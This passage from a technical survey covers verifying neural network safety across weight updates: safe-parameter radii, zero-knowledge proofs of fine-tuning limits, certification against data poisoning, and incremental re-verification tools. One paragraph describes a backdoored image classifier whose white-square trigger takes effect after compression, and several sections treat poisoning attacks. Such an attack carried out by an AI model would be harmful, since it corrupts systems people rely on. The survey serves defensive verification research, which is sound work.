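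The preprint also derives a formula for L in transformers, the type of network behind these language models. The full derivation multiplies each layer's constant by the amplification of all later layers, but the final statement omits those factors. The example radii omit them too, since they match a margin of 0.3 divided by both the number of layers and the one-layer constant. If each of the 27 later layers in a 28-layer model could amplify a change by a factor of 1.5, the first layer's constant would be too small by a factor of about 57,000.

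### Proving that an update obeys a limit

Once a valid radius is known, anyone who can see the weights can easily check an update against it, but a company may want to keep its weights secret. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) addresses this case with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The fine-tuner publishes a commitment, which fixes the new weights while hiding them, and proves that these weights differ from those of a trusted base model only in a permitted way.

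The protocol supports limits on the length and rank of the change to each block of weights, and on the number of changed entries. The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it, so a LoRA update with rank 8 changes each matrix by a sum of at most eight such products. To check the rank limit, the protocol encodes the change as a polynomial in two variables and compares it with the claimed products at one random point. A false claim passes with probability below 2^(−243). To check the number of changed entries, the protocol compares random weighted sums of the claimed and actual changes.

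Shang and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 after fine-tuning it with LoRA. They limited the changes to rank 8 in each of 48 attention matrices, to a length of 3.0 in each of 24 feedforward matrices, and to 200 entries in the word embeddings. The proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It took up 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full list of weight changes. When they lowered the rank limit to 4, the check rejected the attention layers. These numbers come from a prototype that simulates part of the cryptography, so they indicate the likely running times and proof size of a finished system, but not its security.

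The length check can accept updates well over the permitted length ε. It adds up all the weight changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this m times, and accepts the update if no sum exceeds a threshold τ. The security proof depends on a long update probably producing a large sum, but the inequality it cites only shows that large sums are unlikely. With m = 40 and the error rate of 0.005 used in the experiments, τ is about 4.4ε. An update that changes a single weight by 4ε produces only sums of 4ε or −4ε, so it always passes, although the theorem's stated limit is about 1.35ε.

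The reported test results don't fit this threshold either. The check rejected 498 of 500 updates of length 1.5ε that spread the change over many weights. With τ = 4.4ε, it should have rejected only about 13% of them.

Shang and colleagues point out that even a perfect proof of this kind constrains the weights, not what the network does. A limit on rank or on the number of changed entries doesn't limit the size of the change. For example, raising one weight from 1 to 1,000 is a rank-1 change to a single entry.

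Evans and Tanner show that a low-rank change can greatly alter a network's behaviour. They trained VGG16, an image classifier, to behave normally until someone compresses its last layer from rank 10 to rank 8. On images with a white square in the corner, compression raised the share given the attacker's chosen label from 10.1% to 96.2%. The compression subtracts a rank-2 matrix, so a rank-8 limit alone would not have prevented it. However, the attacker prepared the network before compression, whereas Shang and colleagues assume that the original network was trained honestly.

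A length limit does bound the change in output, by L·ε, but this is useful only if L is valid and L·ε is smaller than the margin. The radii that Scrivens computed for the layers of a GPT-2-sized network were about 0.00018, even without the missing amplification factors. The limit of 3.0 is more than 16,000 times larger. (The comparison is rough, because those radii apply to LoRA's small matrices and not to the full weights.)

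Given a verified ball of radius r, a company could show that its updated network is safe by proving that its secret update is shorter than r. The limits on the separate blocks would have to combine to a total length of at most r, and those on the 24 feedforward matrices alone allow 3.0 × √24, or about 14.7.

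## Following every step of a training run

A limit on an update's length doesn't show which updates training could produce. An engineer may know the starting parameters and the training program, but not whether someone has altered part of the training data, an attack known as *data poisoning*. The update set must then come from the training run itself and contain every network that training could have returned. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training, a method for computing such a set.

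### A parameter box that moves with training

Gradient descent processes the training data in batches. For each batch it computes the average gradient g of the loss, which measures the network's error, and replaces θ by θ − α·g, where α is the step size. Abstract Gradient Training does the same with a parameter box. It starts with a box that contains only the initial parameters. At each step it computes limits g_L and g_U on every gradient that could occur for some parameters in the box and some permitted change to the data. It then moves the box's limits:

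new θ_L = θ_L − α·g_U, new θ_U = θ_U − α·g_L.

To bound the gradient, the method represents the weights as ranges and propagates ranges forward through the network, then backward. A ReLU's derivative is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. If the ranges allow both, the method gives the derivative the range [0, 1].

By the main theorem, training on any altered dataset within the attacker's limits produces parameters inside the final box. The proof is by induction. The first box contains the starting point, and if the parameters before a step lie between θ_L and θ_U and the gradient lies between g_L and g_U, then θ − α·g lies between the new limits. So if every network in the final box labels a test image correctly, no permitted change to the data could have made the trained network mislabel it. The *certified accuracy* is the share of test examples that pass this check.

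The theorem assumes fixed initial parameters, data order and settings such as the step size, so a certificate covers a single random seed. The training program needs no changes if the attacker can only alter existing examples by limited amounts.

The attacker can usually alter at most n of the b examples in a batch. For each parameter, the method adds up the highest gradient each of the b examples could have unaltered, adds the n largest increases that altering an example could cause, and divides by b. The result is a valid but loose upper bound on the batch's average gradient, because the method can choose a different set of n examples for each parameter, while a real attacker has to choose one set. The method also allows n altered examples in every batch, even if the attacker can alter only n in total.

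### Clipping when examples can be added freely

If the attacker can insert any example at all, no finite box contains every result. For example, if a model has one parameter θ, trained to match a label y with the loss ½(θ − y)², the gradient is θ − y. With a step size of 0.1, an inserted example with y = 1,000,000 moves θ from 0 to 100,000 in one step.

Sosnin and colleagues therefore *clip* each example's gradient, which means replacing any entry above κ by κ and any entry below −κ by −κ. Now n inserted examples can add at most nκ to the sum. If they replace n existing examples, the average gradient for each parameter is at most

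(sum of the b − n largest upper limits + nκ) / b.

With upper limits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, κ = 1, and one replaced example, this gives (0.9 + 1)/4 = 0.475. Since clipping changes the training procedure, the guarantee applies only to runs that clip in the same way.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a third kind of change, the removal of examples. Removal needs no clipping because it introduces no new gradients. The extension is useful when people ask a company to delete their data. If every network in the box makes the same prediction, retraining without those people's data would not change it, so the company might be able to keep using the model for that prediction.

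### How the box grows

The one-parameter model also shows the method's main weakness. Suppose θ starts at 0, the step size is 0.1, and y is a fixed number that the engineer knows only to be between 0.9 and 1.1. Each step computes

new θ = θ − 0.1·(θ − y) = 0.9·θ + 0.1·y.

After one step θ is 0.1·y, and after two it is 0.19·y, so the exact range after two steps is 0.171 to 0.209. In general, the width of the exact range follows the rule

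new width = 0.9 × old width + 0.02,

where 0.02 is 0.1 times the width of the range for y. The width rises towards 0.2 and never exceeds it.

Interval arithmetic works from the first form of the step. After one step it has the correct range, 0.09 to 0.11. It then bounds the gradient θ − y between 0.09 − 1.1 = −1.01 and 0.11 − 0.9 = −0.79. The new lower limit is 0.09 + 0.079 = 0.169, and the new upper limit is 0.11 + 0.101 = 0.211. The gradient's range is as wide as those of θ and y together, and subtracting one range from another adds their widths, so

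new width = old width + 0.1 × (old width + 0.2) = 1.1 × old width + 0.02.

This happens because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of θ in θ − 0.1·(θ − y) as independent, just as it does with repeated variables within a single network. It therefore combines the lowest θ with the gradient that belongs to the highest θ. In real training, a higher θ has a higher gradient, so the update subtracts more from it. The exact width therefore shrinks by a tenth at each step before the 0.02 is added, while the width in the interval calculation grows by a tenth.

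| Steps | Exact range of θ | Interval range of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 to 0.110 | 0.090 to 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.171 to 0.209 | 0.169 to 0.211 |
| 12 | 0.646 to 0.789 | 0.504 to 0.931 |
| 25 | 0.835 to 1.021 | −0.055 to 1.912 |
| 50 | 0.895 to 1.094 | −10.6 to 12.6 |

By step 25, the interval range again includes 0, the starting value, so it can no longer show that training achieved anything. After 50 steps, the exact range is about 0.20 wide and the interval range is about 23 wide.

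For this model one could simply use the second form, 0.9·θ + 0.1·y, in which θ occurs once and interval arithmetic is exact. That doesn't work in general, even for linear models. Suppose the output is the sum of three parameters that all start at 0. The step for the first is

new θ₁ = 0.9·θ₁ − 0.1·θ₂ − 0.1·θ₃ + 0.1·y.

Each parameter now occurs once, but the new width is still 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1 times the old width, plus 0.02. The three parameters are always equal, which a box cannot represent.

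Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, analysed this growth for a method that also trains with a parameter box. They show that the box's radius grows at every step because subtraction adds the radius of the gradient. For a simplified problem with a single optimum, they also show that training can start to diverge once the box contains the optimum. In the example, this happens at step 12, when the upper limit passes 0.9, the lowest possible value of the optimum. From then on, the range of possible gradients includes positive values, so the lower limit falls while the upper limit keeps rising.

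Lorenz and colleagues conclude that both fewer steps and a smaller step size help, but these aims can conflict. In the one-parameter model, 500 steps of size 0.01 bring θ about as close to y as 50 steps of size 0.1, but the interval width is about 29 with the smaller steps and about 23 with the larger ones.

Clipping limits the box's growth. A clipped gradient has a range no wider than 2κ, so each step can widen the box by at most 2ακ. With κ = 1.1, clipping never changes a real gradient in the example, but it keeps the box's width after 50 steps to at most 11.

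### FullCert's threat model and results

FullCert allows a small change to every training input and to the test input, whereas Abstract Gradient Training can limit the attacker to n examples. FullCert doesn't cover inserted or removed examples, and its training needs no clipping.

Lorenz and colleagues tested FullCert on two binary classification problems. In Two-Moons, the points form two interleaved half circles in the plane, and each coordinate could change by up to 0.001. The other problem is to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and each pixel could change by up to 0.0001. Starting from an untrained model with 50% accuracy, FullCert reached a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons and 60% on the digits. Models first trained on 100 trusted examples ended with higher certified accuracy, but the better the starting model was, the less certified training improved it.

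The permitted changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so an attacker could not save it in such a file. Lorenz and colleagues say the main limit on their method is that the intervals are loose.

### Larger networks with boxes

Abstract Gradient Training handles bigger problems when the altered examples are a small part of large batches. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons to predict household electricity use, with batches of 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.02. The bounds on its test error were informative even in a setting where the attacker could alter every training example. Guarantees were weaker for wider and deeper networks and stronger with larger batches.

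A large batch reduces the width that each step adds, but not the rate at which existing width grows. Suppose the one-parameter model trains on batches of 100 examples, and only one label is uncertain. The rule becomes 1.1 × old width + 0.0002, and the width after 50 steps is about 0.23 instead of 23. But the exact width is about 0.002, so the interval is still about 117 times too wide. At this growth rate, the width reaches 23 after about 48 more steps.

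Two of the larger tests therefore only *fine-tuned* a network, leaving the early layers fixed. In one, Sosnin and colleagues started with a retinal-scan classifier that had two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units. They fine-tuned the dense part on drusen, a disease the network had not seen before, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. When the attacker could instead change each pixel by up to 0.02, altering about 500 scans was enough for the same drop. The other test fine-tuned the dense layers of PilotNet, a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image, on a video with difficult lighting. Fine-tuning reduced the error on that video, but the certified limit on the error got worse as the number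 of uncertain labels rose.

The calculation usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, it took a few seconds. Another method, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the data among 3,000 models and combines their votes, so that a few bad examples can affect only a few votes. Sosnin and colleagues report that it took about 20 hours but gave stronger guarantees in every setting they compared. Deep Partition Aggregation also replaces the original model with an ensemble, whereas Abstract Gradient Training analyses the model that the engineer meant to train.

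Simulated attacks on the electricity network moved its parameters only slightly from their normal path, much less than the boxes around that path allowed. The attacks were simple, so part of the gap may exist only because nobody tried stronger ones.

### The whole run as one optimisation problem

To avoid the growth altogether, one can give a solver all the training steps at once. For the one-parameter model, two steps become

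θ₁ = 0.1·y, θ₂ = θ₁ − 0.1·(θ₁ − y), 0.9 ≤ y ≤ 1.1.

Here θ₁ is a single unknown that occurs twice, so the solver must give it the same value in both places. Minimising and then maximising θ₂ gives its exact range, 0.171 to 0.209.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the data changes, every training step and the test predictions into one mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints (an MIQCP). Each training example i has a 0-or-1 variable sᵢ that indicates whether the attacker alters it. The altered input x̃ᵢ must satisfy

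xᵢ − ε·sᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε·sᵢ,

and the sum of all the s's is at most n. If sᵢ = 0, the example keeps its original value.

The two-weight network v·ReLU(w·x) shows how a training step becomes a list of constraints. Let z = w·x and h = ReLU(z), let a be the usual on/off variable for the ReLU, and let e = v·h − y be the error. With the loss ½e², the gradient for v is e·h and the gradient for w is e·v·a·x. The variable a is also the ReLU's derivative, so the backward calculation needs no new on/off variables. The step is then

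new v = v − α·e·h, new w = w − α·r·x, with q = e·v and r = q·a.

Linear constraints can express q·a exactly, as they did for the bits of a weight, but products such as e·h and e·v make the program quadratic. Each additional training step repeats these constraints with new copies of the weights and neuron values. After the last step, one more copy of the network computes the test predictions, and the solver maximises the number of errors among them.

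(At z = 0 the constraints allow a to be either 0 or 1, while a training program always uses one fixed value there, so the encoding is exact except for such ties. Two of the printed formulas also contain errors. One gives examples with label 0 a gradient of zero, and the formula for the number of test errors counts the correct predictions. These are probably slips, since the reported attacks do reduce accuracy.)

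Sosnin and colleagues had used a similar encoding in 2025, without the test predictions, and worked out how its size grows. For a network with L layers of W neurons, trained for T steps on batches of B examples from a dataset of N, the number of binary variables grows as W·L·B·T + N. The weights add about W²·L·T continuous variables, because every step needs its own copy of them. A network with six layers of 50 neurons, trained for 50 steps on batches of 100, would need about 1.5 million binary variables and 750,000 weight variables. Replacing each product with linear bounds removes the quadratic constraints but needs a separate variable for each product and each example, or about 75 million here.

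### What the exact encoding gains

The 2025 paper compares intervals with the encoding on one small problem. A classifier with 10 parameters trains for 14 steps on 128 points from two half circles, and the attacker can flip one label. The table gives the sum of the widths of the 10 parameter ranges. "Steps per problem" is the number of training steps the solver handles at once before it reduces the result to a box and continues from there.

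| Method | Steps per problem | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Linear relaxation | 14 | 207.7 | 157 s |
| MIQCP | 1 | 198.5 | 290 s |
| MIQCP | 5 | 52.2 | 15.2 h |
| MIQCP | 7 | 65.1 | 18.8 h |
| MIQCP | 14 | 15.3 | 54 min |

Encoding each step precisely but separately reduces the width only from 339.7 to 198.5, while encoding the steps together reduces it to 15.3. The result for seven steps is worse than for five, probably because the solver reached its one-hour limit on more of the individual problems and returned looser bounds.

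Sosnin and colleagues also retrained the model with every possible label flip and found that each limit from the full MIQCP was exact. For a single flip, this takes only 128 training runs, so the solver isn't needed. The solver becomes useful when there are too many combinations to try, or when the data can change continuously. Even a box with exact limits contains parameter combinations that no dataset produces. The 2026 encoding avoids this imprecision because it goes straight from the data to the test predictions.

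The tests of that encoding used models with a single linear layer and ran on eight processor threads with a one-hour limit. On the Iris dataset, the model had four inputs, 80 training examples and 20 test examples. It trained for 16 steps, and the attacker could replace eight examples with arbitrary ones. On a diabetes dataset with 10 inputs and 320 training examples, the attacker could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each. The solver found the worst possible attack on the training loss, which made the loss oscillate instead of settling.

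The third test used 100 half-circle points, nine input features and 40 test points. The solver proved the worst case for up to five flipped labels and ran out of time at six or more. Sosnin and colleagues note that retraining on every combination of flips is also feasible for up to about four flips, which takes about 4.1 million runs with 100 labels. Allowing five flips would take about 79 million runs, so in this test the solver could handle only slightly more flips than exhaustive retraining.

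A solver run that times out still bounds the worst-case damage from an attack. The lower bound is the damage done by the best attack found so far, which is a real attack, and the upper bound is the solver's current limit on the damage any attack could do. Sosnin and colleagues narrowed the gap between these bounds by computing tighter ranges for the test outputs before the main search and by retraining on promising combinations of altered examples to find stronger attacks.

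In all these settings, the earlier interval and step-by-step methods certified 0% accuracy, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets. The exact encoding gives useful guarantees here, but so far only for linear models. Its constraints for ReLUs and their derivatives cover neural networks in principle, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 experiments solve them for a network with a hidden layer.

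## Keeping a proof valid after the weights change

Once training has finished, the new weights are known constants, so the engineer no longer has to consider every update that training could have made. An ordinary verifier would still start over, even after a tiny update. But the old proof contains ranges for the neurons, a list of cases and a reason why each case is safe, and much of this may still be correct for the new weights.

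### Networks that cover both versions

Suppose a looser network can produce every output that the original network produces on the inputs in question. If all of the looser network's outputs are safe, the original is safe too. Cheng and Yan (2020) point out in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* that the same proof holds for an updated network if the looser network can also produce every output that the updated network produces on those inputs.

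Checking that one network covers another can be as hard as verification itself, unless the covering network has a form that makes the check easier. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, by Wei and Liu, uses a covering network with interval weights. The verifier gives every weight a range in advance and proves the property once for the whole interval network. After an update, it only has to check that each new weight is within its range.

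Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x) for x between 0 and 1, and its output must not exceed 2.5. If the weight can be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1, the output lies between 0 and 2.1, so the proof succeeds. When an update moves the weight from 2 to 2.1, the old proof still applies because 1.9 ≤ 2.1 ≤ 2.1, and the verifier doesn't have to recompute the output. If the update moves the weight to 2.15 instead, this check fails even though the output stays below 2.5, and the verifier has to build a new interval around 2.15.

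An interval network is a parameter box like those of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues. Wei and Liu make each interval five times as wide as the largest change they expect in one training step, rather than searching for the largest safe box. If the interval extends five times that change in both directions, it lasts for at least five steps.

The experiment used a network that predicts a person's movements for a robot, with nine inputs and 100 neurons per hidden layer. The network trained for 100 more steps, and the verifier checked it after each one. The verifier divides the input region into 250 parts and computes output ranges for each part. It can reuse this division after an update, and if only the last layer changes, it can also reuse the ranges for all the earlier layers. The table gives the average time per check.

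| What the verifier reuses | All layers change | Only the last layer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.55 s | 11.40 s |
| The division of the input region | 3.90 s | 3.94 s |
| The division and the interval network | 0.43 s | 0.38 s |
| The division, the interval network and the earlier layers' ranges | – | 0.12 s |

Together, the optimizations make the check about 27 times faster when all layers change and 94 times faster when only the last one does. But even without reuse, the verifier proved the property on only about 94% of the input region. Interval weights reduced that coverage by about half a percentage point when all layers changed.

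The method works less well when the weights change faster, because larger updates need wider intervals. When Wei and Liu multiplied the size of the updates by up to five, the speed-up fell.

### Merging neurons into a smaller network

A covering network can also be smaller than the original, which makes the first proof faster. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz introduced a method of this kind in 2020. If the property sets an upper limit on the output, a smaller network covers the original when its output is at least as high on every input.

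The method sorts hidden neurons by whether a higher value raises or lowers the output, and by the sign of their outgoing weights. It splits any neuron with mixed effects into copies that each have only one effect. It can then merge neurons of the same kind. For each source, the merged neuron takes the largest incoming weight if higher values raise the output, and the smallest if they lower it. Its outgoing weight is the sum of the old ones.

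For example, let a and b lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be h₁ + h₂ + h₃, where

h₁ = ReLU(2a − b), h₂ = ReLU(1.8a − b), h₃ = ReLU(b − a).

The highest output is 3.8, and the limit is 5. Merging all three neurons gives 3·ReLU(2a + b), which reaches 9 at a = b = 1. The original network outputs only 1.8 at that point, so the violation is a false alarm.

The method responds by *refining* the smaller network, which means splitting some merged neurons apart again. Here it can restore h₃ and keep h₁ and h₂ together, which gives

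2·ReLU(2a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

This is never more than 4, so the proof succeeds with two neurons instead of three.

The proof for the smaller network also covers some updates. The merged neuron has a weight of 2, so it still covers h₂ if the weight there rises from 1.8 to 1.9, but it no longer covers h₁ if the weight there rises from 2 to 2.1. An engineer who expects such changes can set the merged weight to 2.2 from the start. The highest output is then 4.4, still below the limit, so the proof covers both updates.

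Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's merged neurons have interval weights, which bound the output from both sides but require a special encoding. The network in this example has ordinary weights, so any verifier can check it, but it helps prove only an upper bound.

A verifier can also reuse earlier work during refinement. Normally, it would search the new, larger network from the beginning after each refinement. *Residual reasoning*, which Elboher, Cohen and Katz described in 2022, records the parts of the search where the smaller network has already been proved safe. Since the smaller network covers the refined one, the verifier can skip those parts.

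In 2025, Elboher and colleagues also proposed a way to produce proof certificates for this kind of verification. A certificate has two separate parts, one proving that the small network is safe and the other that it covers the original. After a weight update, the engineer could keep the first part and replace only the second. Cheng and Yan similarly propose reusing a covering network after fine-tuning, but they don't test it.

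### Reusing the ranges between layers

Cheng and Yan's tests instead reuse the ranges that the verifier computed for the neurons in the old proof. The ranges for each layer form a box of possible values, labeled S₁ for the first layer, S₂ for the second, and so on. The old proof still holds if the new first layer maps every permitted input into S₁, each middle layer maps every point of the previous box into the next one, and the last layer maps every point of the box before it to a safe output. These checks are independent, so they can run in parallel.

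Checking one layer at a time can fail because the saved range has no slack. If a neuron's input lies between 0 and 1 and its weight is 2, the tightest range for its output is 0 to 2, and changing the weight to 2.1 lets the output exceed that range. Checking two layers together with an exact solver can help, since interval arithmetic often overestimates the range after two layers, so the new outputs may still fit within the saved range.

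Cheng and Yan show this with a small network whose two inputs lie between −1 and 1:

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂), n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃).

Interval arithmetic gives n₄ a range from 0 to 12, although its true maximum is 6, because n₁ and n₂ cannot both be high. The original example studies a wider range of inputs, but the same reasoning applies to a weight change. If the −2 in n₂ becomes −2.1, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 12.2, outside the saved range. A mixed-integer program finds that the true maximum is 6.2, well inside it. If the later layers pass their own checks, the property still holds.

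When one layer fails its check, the verifier can compute a wider range for that layer and propagate it through the layers that follow. If the range computed at a later layer fits inside the one saved for that layer, the rest of the old proof applies. In the worst case, no later range fits, and the verifier has to check the whole network again.

Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that uses a camera to follow a lane. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, so the proofs cover ranges of image features rather than images. They fine-tuned the network four times and split each check into two parts. The new checks took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original verification time, counting only the slower part because both are assumed to run at once. The first check saved the least time because that network was already quick to verify.

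### Starting from the old case tree

A complete verifier spends much of its time determining which ReLUs to split. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, by Ugare and colleagues, introduces IVAN, a tool that saves the resulting tree of cases and starts from it when the weights change.

Reusing the tree is valid because its cases cover every possibility, whatever the weights are. A ReLU's input is either negative or not, so every input to the new network belongs to one of the final cases. If the verifier proves the property in every case, the property holds. If it can't settle a case, it splits that case further, as an ordinary verifier would. IVAN is therefore still sound and complete, provided that the new network has the same structure as the old one.

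In an example with four ReLUs, the original proof splits four times and computes nine bounds, one for each case and subcase in the tree. For the updated network, IVAN can start from the five final cases and compute only five bounds, with no splits.

IVAN also removes splits that helped little in the first verification. It judges a split by the smaller of the improvements in its two cases. Suppose the property requires a lower bound of at least 0, the bound before a split is −7, and the two cases have bounds of −6.9 and 2. The split proves the property in one case but improves the other bound by only 0.1, so IVAN deletes the split. It keeps the later splits from the −6.9 case because that case is closer to the problem before the split. In the four-ReLU example, this leaves only three cases to check. If new splits are needed, IVAN uses the recorded improvements to choose them.

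Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers whose weights they rounded to 16 or 8 bits, and on the same classifiers after random changes to every weight. The table gives IVAN's speed-up over a verifier that starts from scratch, so a value below 1 means IVAN was slower.

| Classifier | Neurons | 16 bits | 8 bits | 2% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
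| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, standard | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The gain shrinks as the weight changes get larger, and at 10% it disappears in all but one case. At that size, the old splits no longer suit the new network, and the verifier would do better to choose new ones.

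Most of the time saved comes from a few hard problems. In the best case, IVAN reduced a tree of 345 nodes to 28 and finished in 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. On easy problems, where the tree is small, IVAN was sometimes slightly slower because storing the tree takes time. On the aircraft networks, where the verifier splits the input region instead of the ReLUs, IVAN was 9.5 times faster after rounding to 16 bits and 3.1 times faster after rounding to 8.

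Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old tree always works after a small enough change to the last layer. Suppose the property is that a weighted sum of the outputs, with weights C, is not negative. Let m be the lowest value of this sum that the old proof allows, and let η be the length of the longest list of values that can enter the last layer. The old tree still proves the property if the change to the last layer's weights is no longer than

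m / (|C|·η).

For example, if m is 0.5, |C| is 1 and η is 10, the last layer can change by up to 0.05. This is the radius m/L from the section on balls of safe parameters, with L = |C|·η. The circular argument in that section doesn't arise here, because the values entering the last layer don't depend on that layer's weights, so the same L is valid for changes of any size.

### Replaying an SMT search

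SMT solvers can reuse earlier work when someone adds or deletes a constraint. But a weight update slightly changes nearly every constraint, so the rules a solver learned from the old constraints may be wrong for the new ones. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepInc, a tool that tests whether the original reason for closing each case still applies.

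Reluplex closes a case when one of its linear equations contradicts the bounds on the variables. Suppose a network's output is y = 0.4h₁ + 0.6h₂, and a counterexample requires y ≥ 0.5. In the case where the second ReLU is inactive, h₂ is 0. If h₁ is at most 0.8, y is at most 0.32, so this case contains no counterexample. If an update changes the weight 0.4 to 0.42, the maximum y rises to 0.336, which is still below 0.5. DeepInc can confirm this from one equation, without repeating the search that led to that equation.

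The variables' bounds also depend on the weights, so DeepInc recomputes them for the new network. It tightens them with linear programming, because tighter bounds are more likely to produce a contradiction. If it finds no contradiction, DeepInc continues with an ordinary Reluplex search within that case.

If the old network had a counterexample, DeepInc looks for a new one in the same case. If it finds none, it moves on to cases the first search never reached, starting with those that differ from that case in the fewest ReLU decisions. It checks previously safe cases last.

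The original design also restored the equations' final form from the old search. Yang and colleagues found that this rarely helped and left it out of their experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from the list of cases, as in IVAN, and the tighter limits.

DeepInc was tested on five aircraft networks with seven properties, after some or all of the weights were changed at random by up to 0.1%, 1%, 3% or 5%. It was faster than Marabou in 81% of the tests, and Marabou's total running time was twice as long. DeepInc was about 42 times faster on properties that were false and about 1.6 times faster on properties that held. Between 86% and 89% of the old safe cases needed no new search, and this share hardly changed with the size of the update.

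DeepInc was slower when the update moved the counterexample. In every test where DeepInc was slower and a counterexample was found, the counterexample was in a different case from the old one, so DeepInc had first searched in the wrong place. When DeepInc was faster, the counterexample was in the same case more than 90% of the time.

None of the random updates made a true property false or a false property true, so the tests don't show how quickly DeepInc would find the problem when an update breaks a property, which is the result an engineer most needs to know about.

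Yang and colleagues took the unchanged verdicts as a reason to limit each weight change to a few per cent when repairing a faulty network, hoping that its other properties would still hold. This limit is only a rule of thumb, because a property with a very small margin can fail after a much smaller change, especially when the change is not random, as in a repair.

### Sharing proofs between similar questions

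Verifying one network often takes hundreds of similar proofs. For example, checking whether an attacker can change an image's label by changing any three pixels requires a separate proof for each choice of three pixels. *Proof sharing* avoids repeating the later part of these proofs.

The verifier chooses a layer and finds a box of neuron values, called a *template*, from which the rest of the network always gives the correct label. To check a new property, it computes the range of values at that layer. If the range lies inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

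A template's proof depends only on the layers after it. If an update changes only the earlier layers, the template remains valid, and the verifier only has to compute the new ranges up to the template's layer. If the later layers change too, the verifier has to prove each template again. Proving them again may still be worthwhile, because earlier methods used at most four templates for a few hundred questions. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic showed in 2022 that templates can carry over from a network to a compressed version of it, though only for certain kinds of input change and with incomplete verifiers.

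Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when templates save time on a single network. Suppose the network has L layers, the template is at layer k, and a share ρ of the questions fall inside a template. The speed-up is

1 / (1 + c − ρ·(L − k)/L),

where c is the time spent building and comparing templates, as a fraction of the normal verification time. For a seven-layer network with a template at layer 3, c = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, the speed-up is about 1.56. If ρ falls to 0.15, it is about 0.99, so the templates waste time. A template at an earlier layer skips more of the network, but only if enough questions still fall inside it.

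A template has to be wide enough to contain many questions and narrow enough to prove the property. These aims conflict when the questions have different *unstable* neurons. A neuron is unstable if its range before the ReLU includes both negative and positive values, which forces the verifier to approximate. A template that contains a question's range has at least the same unstable neurons. If three questions each have a different unstable neuron, a template that covers all three has at least three, so its bounds may be too loose to prove the property.

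Das and colleagues therefore measure the share of neurons that are stable across all the questions. They find that templates are very unlikely to give any speed-up when this share is low. They compared networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained in six ways on digits and on photographs, and the share of questions that fell inside a template varied widely.

The tool FastCert first tries a small sample of queries, then decides which layers to put templates at, or uses none if they are unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the previous template method. Choosing the layers well therefore helps, but it doesn't remove the conflict between wide and precise templates.

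### Guarantees that hold for any weights

All these methods make a second proof faster, but if the first version of a network is too large to verify, there is no proof to reuse. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by proving a property of the program around a model, so the proof does not involve the model's weights.

SEVerA builds *agents*, programs that call language models and other tools to carry out a task. A language model writes the program and gives each call a contract, a logical formula that the call's output must satisfy. When the program runs, it checks each output from the model against the contract. If an output fails, the program can try again, and if no output passes, it returns a fallback answer. A verifier has already proved that the fallback satisfies the contract.

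Every answer has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so the contract holds for any input and any weights. The verifier can then prove the whole program correct from the contracts alone. Training can change the weights freely afterwards, without a box, a ball or another proof.

The same idea works for the earlier two-weight network, whose output v·ReLU(w·x) must not exceed 1.5. The program runs the network, returns its output if it is at most 1.5, and otherwise returns 1, so it is safe for every w and v. When both weights are 1.2, the program never uses the fallback. When both are 2, the network's output is 4x, and the program returns 1 for every x above 0.375. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fallback then replaces the network's answer more than 60% of the time, which makes the program much less useful.

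SEVerA searches for candidate programs, verifies that they satisfy the required rules for all parameter values, and then trains the models inside them to do the task better. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on finding mathematical formulas, using tools while following a company's policies, and verifying programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. SEVerA broke none of the required rules and performed better than the alternatives, including ones without formal constraints. The better performance is the more informative result, because the proof guarantees only that the rules hold.

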